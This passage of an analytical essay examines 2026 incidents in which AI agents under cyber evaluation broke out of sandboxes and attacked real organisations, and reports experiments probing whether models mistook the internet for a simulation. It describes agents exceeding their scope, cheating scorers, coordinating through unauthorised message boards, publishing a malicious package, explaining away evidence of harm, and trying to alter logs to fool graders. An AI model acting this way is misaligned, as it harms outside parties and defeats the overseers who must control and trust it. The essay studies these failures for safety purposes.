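OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". The agents then found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Willison points out that JFrog's release notes for the fixed version list eight vulnerabilities, though the escape may not have involved all of them. This supports the view that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do.

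It may have underestimated the agents as a group even more than the individual model. According to OpenAI, this was the first known case of an automated collective attacking without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One agent handed out about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of that work. A company that tests its agents one at a time would learn little about what they can do as a group. The group still had clear limits, as it never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that the investigators examined.

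The argument that OpenAI underestimated its agents' capability is weaker for its July decisions than for its May ones, because by 6 July it knew that the agents had taken administrator control of a server. If its leaders still misjudged the danger, the more likely reason is that they hadn't been told what the responders knew or hadn't taken it in.

The case also involved a capability shortfall. The agents put great effort into evading a check that did not exist. Some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the programs they had to attack, though the investigators could find no good reason for this belief. An agent that understood the test correctly could have submitted its flag and left Hugging Face alone, but it would still have cheated and would have been no more willing to respect its instructions.

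### What commentators made of it

Several people with a background in security or computing did not think the model had misbehaved. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward both said that it had done what someone asked it to do. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue* that systems built for ExploitGym are meant to get round internet restrictions and break into servers. He sees no "rogue" agent and no surprising new ability, and blames OpenAI's sloppiness.

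Newport is right that the choice of words shaped the early debate. The headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) suggests a machine that had turned on its makers, which the investigators' later findings do not support. But it is hard to avoid describing software in human terms, and Newport himself writes that the harness "dutifully" tried to carry out a plan. The argument for an alignment failure can also be made without such terms. Training rewarded out-of-scope conduct, which became more common, and agents took actions they had written were outside their scope. This does not require an agent to resent its instructions or have a secret purpose.

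His account fits the later evidence less well in other respects. ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to a particular flaw in a particular program, so breaking into an outside company was not part of the test. He also describes one system carrying out a plan, but the investigators found hundreds of agents dividing up the work over several days.

Others focus on how OpenAI is run rather than on the technology. Gravestein (2026), in *The great misalignment*, reports that fifteen attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the hack. They wrote that the incident showed OpenAI was either unable or unwilling to ensure its products are safe. A diagnosis of poor governance fits the repeated warnings well, because people had information and made decisions that let the evaluations continue. It explains less about why the agents behaved as they did, unless it also covers OpenAI's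 decisions about their training.

On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI trying to succeed at its task in unintended ways. Mowshowitz thinks that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough if models keep improving, and that developers must fix the training process, which he says nobody knows how to do. In a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators describes the incident as a major warning shot that might also be the last.

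This case does not fully support Mowshowitz's conclusion, because a more restricted environment might have prevented the attack without any change in training. His argument is stronger as a forecast about more capable models that behave the same way.

### OpenAI's change of description

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The company also referred to an "unprecedented cyber incident". These security terms accurately described what had happened to Hugging Face but did not explain why the agents had done it.

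In August, by contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report also refers to misaligned behaviour and has a chapter on the lessons for alignment.

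The description of the main model also changed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) shows that OpenAI at first presented it as a pre-release model, even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report describes it as a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Both descriptions can be true, since "pre-release" may only have meant that the public did not have it, but the term suggests a product that OpenAI planned to release rather than an experiment.

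Between July and August, OpenAI changed how it classified the attack on Hugging Face, and by August it had reviewed the agents' reasoning and training. It was already aware of misalignment before this change. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had disclosed alignment problems with another internal model the day before it admitted its part in the intrusion. Fortune describes an earlier case, from May, in which an OpenAI model got round its sandbox to post benchmark results on GitHub, although it had been told to post them to an internal Slack channel.

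OpenAI qualifies the newer description by calling the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Although the combination may well have been rare, its individual parts were not. OpenAI's own review found that cheating and infrastructure probing were increasing during training, and several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been making various kinds of unauthorised message boards since at least May.

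The choice of category may already have affected the outcome in June. A cybersecurity tool raised the alert on 27 June, and the people who handled it found that the traffic came from a hacking test and let the test run. A reviewer looking for misaligned behaviour might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated had a message board. OpenAI now acknowledges that the behaviour of agents does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents.

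## Telling a mistaken belief from a bad disposition

OpenAI changed its description of the Hugging Face attack after reading its agents' reasoning and reviewing their training. Anthropic also revised its account of several incidents in 2026 and published the experiments behind the revision. Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems while writing that everything they could reach was part of an exercise. If they attacked only because they believed this, the people who had misinformed them were mainly at fault. If they would have attacked anyway, the models' dispositions were also at fault.

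### Four exercises that reached the real internet

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) described three incidents, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) added a fourth. Each time, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt said there was no internet connection, but the test environments were misconfigured and had one. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, but they kept their safety training. Each run used a single agent and lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

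Mythos 5 read in an exercise document that one of its fictional targets regularly installed a Python package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and it looked for a phone number to get one. It could not find money to pay for a number, but eventually found an email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour of its publication, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

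Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its intended target, so it searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine, which the test environment automatically shut down after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine, reached the internet and ran experiments to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, mistook neighbouring systems for other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. It stopped hundreds of actions later, when it recognised a real company.

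In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 mistakenly made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others and finds it less worrying, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

### From an operational failure to two alignment issues

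On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had some good reasons. The prompt told the models that they were offline, hacking exercises often include realistic details, and the task itself called for an attack. No model had defeated a barrier to get online. Anthropic was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had examined, had stopped without being told to.

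The same post contained evidence against this verdict. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged them. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and continued the attack anyway, so a belief that the target was fictional cannot explain its behaviour.

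By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and recklessness. By recklessness it meant a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It still thought the false statement in the prompt had contributed, and it had not settled whether the models knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

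The September assessment kept the term recklessness but renamed the first issue biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. "Biased" is a weaker term than "motivated", since a model can misread evidence in a consistent direction without doing so for a purpose. Lemieux and Abouzeid are more cautious still and use both labels to describe patterns of behaviour, not traits of the model.

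Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause of the incidents and believes that isolating the environments properly would have prevented them.

That was a weak basis because the agent would write the same words under either explanation. An agent that sincerely mistakes the internet for a simulation will write that it is in a simulation, but so will an agent looking for a reason to continue, because the claim removes the objection to its next step. Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July and published six days later, which left little time to do more than read the transcripts.

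### What each explanation predicts

If an agent attacks a company only because it thinks the company is fictional, convincing it that the company is real should stop the attack. An agent disposed to finish the task whatever the harm would probably continue even after learning this.

The investigator has to correct the belief that led the agent to act. An agent may know that a company exists but mistakenly think the company has permitted the attack. More proof that the company exists will not stop this agent, but that does not show that it would attack without permission.

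Biased reasoning further complicates the test because the bad disposition then produces the mistaken belief. An agent that wants to continue explains away signs that its target is real, and the resulting belief lets it continue. A blunt correction may stop this agent as well as an honestly mistaken one. However, as strong but inconclusive evidence accumulates, the honestly mistaken agent should become more hesitant, while the biased one is likely to find new excuses.

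### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

Anthropic first examined Mythos 5's chain of thought. For 72% of its actions, the model's reasoning treated what it saw as part of the simulation, and for 27% it didn't address whether what it saw was real. It clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1%. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. In five places, it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of the five came while it was considering a harmful action, which weakens them as evidence of indifference.

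The early Opus 4.6 never questioned in writing whether it had permission to attack. It may still have had doubts, because models do not write down everything that affects what they do.

Investigators can also cut a recorded run short, insert a question from a human and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400, even though evidence that its actions could affect real systems had been accumulating. Anthropic takes the early answers to suggest that Mythos 5 knowingly did something that might cause harm.

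A model's answers depend heavily on how the investigator asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when told that no operator would read the reply. A general question such as "What's going on?" often led to a different account than a direct question about the internet.

Leading questions are a particular problem. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation to attack the company. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The internal research model also conceded, at least partly, whenever Anthropic suggested that its reasoning had been one-sided. A model that tends to agree with its questioner would make the same concessions, much as Replit's agent gave a confession that fitted Lemkin's accusation.

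The models' behavior after answering is more informative. Anthropic asked the internal research model 300 times whether it would take its next step if it knew that the target was real. It said no in 225 cases and then continued with the task in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it fell back on certainty that there was no risk, although an honest estimate of risk should not change just because someone asks what follows from it.

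### Showing the evidence to a fresh instance

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs by showing each output from the run to a separate copy of the model that had not seen the rest. These copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, whereas the original had labelled only 1% that way. For the internal research model, while it was deliberating about the internet, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%. The models could therefore read the evidence correctly, which counts against a capability failure.

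The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly about each output, while the original volunteered its views. The copies also lacked the rest of the session, in which the original had read Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet connection. An agent that trusted this assurance would reasonably need strong evidence to give it up. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the network is a simulation, which means odds of 99 to 1, and that each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each sign then halves the odds:

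Odds of a simulation after *n* signs = 99 / 2ⁿ

After one sign, the agent should still be 98% sure that the internet isn't real. After seven, the odds of that are 99 to 128, so it should think the internet is probably real. The calculation treats the signs as independent, although a single assumption, such as an extremely elaborate simulation, could explain many of them at once. The assurance can therefore excuse some early misreadings, but it is a poor excuse for nearly 1,900 actions in which Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

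### Rerunning the incidents with edited evidence

Resampling tests the explanations more directly. The investigator reruns the model from a chosen point in the recording, often after editing the evidence it sees, and counts how often it takes the same action. The result does not depend on the model's own explanation of its behavior. But the edits can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, another Claude model has to invent the replies to any further commands, and the model may be continuing misconduct from earlier in the recording.

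Anthropic first reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package. In about 11% of unedited reruns, the model wrote that the target might be real. Adding signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details, raised this to 88%. But the model took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without these edits. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

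A direct statement worked much better. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Anthropic also inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when this message came immediately before its next turn. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one turn since the message, and in 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. The model could clearly follow the instruction, but a few turns of its own activity weakened the instruction's effect. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two models it studied in depth.

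Opus 4.7 responded to a different correction, being told that access was forbidden. In unedited reruns it approached the real company's systems 69% of the time. Most of this was reading, but in 21% of reruns it tried to change data, get past a login or scan for weaknesses. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already knew the company was real. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the overall rate to 23% and the rate of more aggressive actions to 2%. When a message from the operator forbade access, the model did not approach the systems in any rerun.

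Given these results, a mistaken belief about permission is a good explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour, but such a mistake would not be innocent. The model questioned who owned the system or whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of reruns. It assumed it was allowed to attack the company because the company was reachable and had the right name. An agent that respects only written limits would behave the same way.

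The internal research model is the clearest example of why one recording is not enough to judge a model. In July, Anthropic had found it reassuring that this model recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It never backed off when the company name was fictitious, so the real name made some difference.

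A model that rarely stops within ten actions might still stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, the chance that it had stopped after *k* blocks would be 1 − 0.945ᵏ, which passes one half after 13 blocks, or 130 actions. If its decisions depend on one another, as the momentum effect suggests, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

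The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model backed off every time they wrote that the situation was real and never when they wrote that it was a simulation, so its conclusion about reality clearly affected what it did. But this test doesn't show whether the model would have reached either conclusion from the evidence. When Anthropic reran the period of deliberation, the model wrongly concluded 75% of the time that the internet was a simulation.

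Giving the internal research model a way to stop also made a large difference. Anthropic told it that if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the run without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. When reruns started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it ended every one within four turns. When they started from the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it ended 40% of them within ten turns. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that agents overreach less when they can hand a blocked task to a human. It also suggests that the model kept looking for something to attack because it saw no acceptable way to finish, not because it was determined to attack someone.

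### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Anthropic's remaining method examines activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it produces each piece of text. One tool translates patterns of activations into paragraphs of plain English. Another measures how closely a pattern resembles the one that usually comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings a simulation. In 44 of these (19%), the translation tool indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. The second tool detected words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in comparable text. If the tools are right, the model had doubts that it did not write down.

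But the translation tool can invent things. It described some of Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the phrase may describe only that text. Such signals appeared in only 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic treats these findings as weak evidence and puts more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is debatable because both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, which is in dispute.

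### Results for the three models

| Model | Hypothesis | Predicted result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It honestly mistook the internet for a simulation | Signs of reality make it attack less | It expressed more doubt (11% to 88%) but went outside its sandbox as often (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | It would attack whatever it believed | Even a flat statement that the host is real does not stop it | It abandoned the original upload route every time |
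| Opus 4.7 | It thought the company was fictional | Proof that the company exists makes it stop | Almost no change (69% to 67%) |
| Opus 4.7 | It thought it had permission | A notice forbidding access makes it stop | A banner cut the rate to 23%, and an operator's message to 0% |
| Internal research model | It honestly mistook the internet for a simulation | A real company's name makes it stop | It backed off in 5.5% of reruns with the real name and 0% with a fictitious one |
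| Internal research model | It carried on because it saw no acceptable way to stop | A way to end the task makes it stop | It ended the task in every rerun when its target disappeared |

Biased reasoning fits both results for Mythos 5, because the model continued for as long as the evidence left room for an excuse. An honestly mistaken agent should have hesitated more as its stated doubts grew, and an agent that did not care whether its victims were real would have ignored the flat statement too. If an alignment failure is harm from an unwanted disposition, this was one. It is unclear whether it meets Google DeepMind's definition, which requires the system to cause harm knowingly, because the only evidence that Mythos 5 privately knew better comes from its early answers and from tools that Anthropic does not fully trust.

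The comparison with other models also points to disposition. When Anthropic gave nine models the recording up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of reruns, the lowest rate of any model. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined every time, though they had the same misleading prompt and the same evidence. On the internal research model's recording, however, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5 declined in about 38% of reruns. A model's behavior in one situation therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

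### Whether training produced the bias

If biased reasoning is a disposition, changing the training should change it. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training and did not find a single cause. A classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of training episodes for mild forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. The rate did not rise as training continued, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged the habit consistently.

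In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that nothing around it was real. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox. Since most training takes place in simulations, a model that always assumes it is in one will almost always be correct, and its scores will not reveal the assumption until someone connects it to the real internet. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, except that the model wrongly carries over a belief about the world, along with the view that this belief permits such acts.

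Anthropic also took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further with extra exercises designed to teach limits, including impossible tasks that gave a reward only for accepting failure. It then tested for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The shared starting point averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises about 2.8.

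Anthropic had trained an early version of Mythos 5 with some of these exercises but left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. It also penalized the final version for asking unnecessary questions during training, so the missing exercises may not account for the whole difference. The result is still better evidence about where a disposition comes from than OpenAI's review of its training runs, because Anthropic varied the training and measured what changed.

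In a more extreme experiment in the opposite direction, Anthropic trained an Opus model on 80 environments that it had found, through monitoring or reviews, to be open to reward hacking. This model attacked in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while none of Anthropic's production models did. Anthropic says only that flawed environments may have contributed to the four real incidents, and the experiment does not show that reward hacking caused them.

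### Could the edited recordings have looked like tests?

Every rerun was a simulation, so a model that called its surroundings fake was right. Perhaps Mythos 5 noticed something artificial in the edited recordings and continued because it knew nobody would be hurt. In that case, the 45% rate would be weak evidence of what the model would do to real people.

This objection is much stronger against the reruns than against the incidents themselves, in which the internet was real and the same model attacked. It also doesn't easily explain why a flat statement stopped Mythos 5 and a banner restrained Opus 4.7, since a model that had seen through the edits had no reason to obey them. But a model that suspects a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Earlier in 2026, METR warned in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 that awareness of being tested might weaken the results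 of the company's alignment assessment. The error could therefore go in either direction. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models' better behaviour reflects improved training or recognition of the test.

Unfaithful reasoning is a subtler problem. Anthropic knows that its edits made Mythos 5 write about reality more often, but not whether they changed what guided its actions. If the model still believed the internet was a simulation while writing that it might be real, its continued attacks could have come from a stubborn mistake, and the flat statement may have been the first edit to change that belief. Resampling can test why the model acted without relying on the model's own account, but checking whether a correction has worked still depends on what the model writes.

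A stubborn mistake of this kind would do little to restore the July verdict. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw the outputs separately had little trouble interpreting them, so the stubbornness came from how the model handled a long task. A developer would have to change that in the model, because no one can correct every false belief an agent might form over 34 hours.

### Independent checks

Anthropic built the models, chose the edits and relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results, which its staff could not check in full. It has an obvious interest in the verdict, but its revision went against it, since a developer can more easily blame a partner's misconfigured environment than its own model. Its more reassuring claims deserve closer scrutiny, such as its view in September that the misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. Anthropic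 published the full Mythos 5 recording so that others could test its analysis.

The best outside evidence comes from AISI's investigation of Mythos 5's attack on a public software project. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the attack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The agent nevertheless treated the people who ran the project as part of the exercise.

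The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. This is a worse result than Anthropic's, in which a flat statement stopped the original attack. The correction's position may partly explain the difference, since reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within a few turns, and a summary describes events further back. AISI also found that the model, in its mistaken justifications, never took a simulated person for a real one. Honest confusion should sometimes produce that error too.

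In their report on the AISI investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This advice would have ruled out the July verdict, which excused the conduct because of that reasoning. AISI also has an interest in finding a fault in the model, because it ran the test that went wrong and such a fault makes AISI's own decisions look less important. But it had already published an account of those decisions, and it reached its conclusion about biased reasoning separately from Anthropic.

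Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* on 23 October 2026, the same day AISI's findings appeared. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as saying that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these", which seems to conflict with the company's September reassurance about ordinary use.

METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. It does not appear to have published its findings by late October. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of a different document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication,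 though it made no redactions. To test the September assessment independently, METR would need access to the models so that it could choose its own edits and rerun the incidents without relying on Anthropic's selection.

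## When several causes are each necessary

Rerunning an incident can show that a model's disposition contributed to the harm, but it can't rule out other causes. Proper isolation would probably have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package. Using Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 instead would probably also have prevented the harm, since both declined every time to carry out the same plan. Asking whether the network or the model was the real cause therefore makes little sense.

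People still tend to pick one cause. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a news item from the security consultancy IANS, names a single cause in its headline. CyberScoop, a security news site, summarised the same OpenAI report as concluding that the failure was one of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI itself lists misaligned habits, safeguards that it had not extended to internal tests, unknown software flaws and weak escalation of early warnings.

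### But-for causes

A but-for cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Halpern (2014) traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Most events have several but-for causes. In one of his examples, a forest is so wet that it will burn only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either were missing, there would be no fire, so both are but-for causes.

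The test also covers failures to act. If a doctor forgets to treat a patient, the patient stays ill because of it. The hospital may have 99 other doctors who could also have treated him, but nobody would call them all causes. Halpern excludes them by considering what is normal, since doctors do not usually treat patients assigned to someone else. Similarly, a fire needs oxygen, but people treat oxygen as a background condition because it is nearly always there.

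Much of the disagreement over whether to label a failure as alignment or containment is about what to treat as normal. Someone who expects any capable model to cheat under pressure will see the open network as the cause, while someone who expects every sandbox to have undiscovered flaws will blame the model's decision to attack. Halpern admits that this gives the analyst a lot of freedom, because a suitable choice of what is normal can make any causal claim false.

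Agreed standards limit the freedom to choose which necessary cause to blame. When a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, people blame the force of the crash if the belt met the legal standard, but the belt can count as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law requires. AISI's open internet connection is likewise more than a background condition, because the institute used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

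### The chance of harm as a product

For an agent to harm an outsider, a route out has to be open, the agent has to attempt something harmful, the attempt has to succeed, and nobody must interrupt it in time. The chance of harm on one run is therefore a product of four chances:

P(harm) = P(route) × P(attempt | route) × P(success | attempt) × P(no interruption | success)

The vertical bar means "given", and each chance applies only when all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route is open in 20% of runs, the agent attempts an attack in 10% of those, half of the attempts succeed, and nobody interrupts 80% of the successful ones. The chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 8 harmful runs in 1,000.

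| Factor | Invented value | Harmful runs per 1,000 if halved | Harmful runs per 1,000 if five percentage points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open route | 20% | 4 | 6 |
| Attempt | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Success | 50% | 4 | 7.2 |
| No interruption | 80% | 4 | 7.5 |

Halving any factor halves the risk, and reducing any factor to zero removes it. These numbers should not be read as percentages of blame, because if each factor is blamed for the harm that removing it would prevent, each gets 100% and the total is 400%. The last column shows where a small improvement would help most, which depends on how large each factor already is, not on who was at fault.

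The factors correspond only roughly to the three kinds of failure. Open routes and missed interruptions are containment failures. The rate of attempts mostly reflects the agent's disposition, but a capability shortfall can also raise it, because an agent that misreads its scope will attempt more. Underestimated capability is the difference between the success rate the designers assumed and the real one, and is not itself one of the factors. Designers who assumed a success rate of 5% in this example would have expected 0.8 harmful runs in 1,000, a tenth of the true number, and might have accepted barriers they would otherwise have rejected.

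### Degree of responsibility

The but-for test fails when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the harm. If lightning and a match both set fire to a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down, removing one would not have prevented the fire, so the test wrongly implies that neither caused it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting how far each cause is from being decisive. They define its degree of responsibility as

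1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. A candidate who wins an election 6–5 would have lost if any one supporter had switched, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters have to switch before a sixth becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. Something that was not a cause at all has a degree of 0. "Responsibility" here refers only to causation. The measure deliberately leaves out intentions, so it does not settle who is morally or legally responsible.

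Suppose an attack needed a bad disposition, enough ability and a weak barrier. Removing any one of them would have prevented the attack, so *k* is 0 for all three and each has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3, and they can exceed 1 in total because they are not shares of a whole.

Suppose two routes out are open and either would be enough. Closing one makes no difference unless the other is closed too, so *k* is 1 and each route has a degree of 1/2. The disposition and the ability still have a degree of 1. The fact that at least one route was open also has a degree of 1, so the disposition does not count as twice as important as the barriers. Dividing up the agents has the same effect. If any one of ten agents would have carried out the attack alone, each agent's decision has a degree of 1/10, but the disposition they share has a degree of 1. The numbers are useful only when people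 have agreed on how finely to divide the causes.

The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the case with two routes. After OpenAI's responders blocked the paths that agents had used to take control of the package server, agents got online through a separate flaw. If both flaws were already in the software and either would have let the agents reach Hugging Face, each had a degree of 1/2 while both were open. Closing one raised the degree of the other to 1, although the other flaw had not changed. In that case, the responders' repair was necessary but could not have prevented the attack by itself.

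A route that agents could have used but didn't is harder to score. Chockler and Halpern discuss a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but Billy's falls to 0 if the model also records whose rock hit the bottle. By the same reasoning, an unused route has a degree of 0 for a past attack.

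A developer who used these scores as a list of repairs would therefore leave the unused route open for the next agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an agent that tried to download a public dataset from an Australian health agency. When a security service blocked the download, the agent fetched the same file from a server where the agency kept material before publishing it on its main site. They recommend that developers check for this kind of displacement after every countermeasure.

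Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to judge how well a system tolerates faults. A part with a degree of 1 is critical because the outcome depends on it alone, and designers want as few such parts as possible. Spare routes give attackers the same tolerance, because their plan still works if they lose any one route.

### When changing one factor changes another

The product formula is correct for any fixed set of conditions, but it is misleading when someone changes one factor and assumes the others will stay the same.

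A more capable agent is more likely to succeed, and it can also find flaws that a weaker one would miss, which gives it more routes to choose from. In the invented example, suppose a new model raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. If nothing else changed, 12 runs in 1,000 would be harmful. But if the new model also finds a route in 40% of runs instead of 20%, 24 would be harmful, twice as many as the developer expected.

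The barriers can affect how often agents attempt an attack. In the Hugging Face case, the package server gave agents both a way out and a place to exchange messages. OpenAI describes one agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that it should not harm infrastructure outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Separating the agents properly would have prevented the message as well as removing the shared route.

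The harness also affects a model's propensity to cause harm. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. In the invented example, a hundredfold fall in attempts would reduce harmful runs from 8 in 1,000 to 8 in 100,000. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that OpenAI's result comes from a bundle of measures in one setting, so it does not show which of them worked. Still, propensity is not a fixed property of a model, and a low rate of attempts in a finished product may be a poor guide to how the same model would behave without the product's safeguards.

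How well monitoring works also depends on the agent, because an agent that writes persuasive reasons for its actions may convince whoever checks them. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and a monitor that did this would miss the misconduct the agent justified most persuasively.

Training can make this worse. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" hid their intentions and continued to misbehave. Suppose that such training halves the rate of attempted attacks but raises the share that the monitor misses from 20% to 40%. The risk is the same as before, but the developer might believe that the training had worked because the monitor would report far fewer attacks.

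Oversight can work even when an agent tries to deceive its overseers. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to fool the automated grader, but none of the observed attempts affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw. When an agent cannot alter the evidence, the chance of interrupting it depends less on its honesty.

### Root causes and systems accounts

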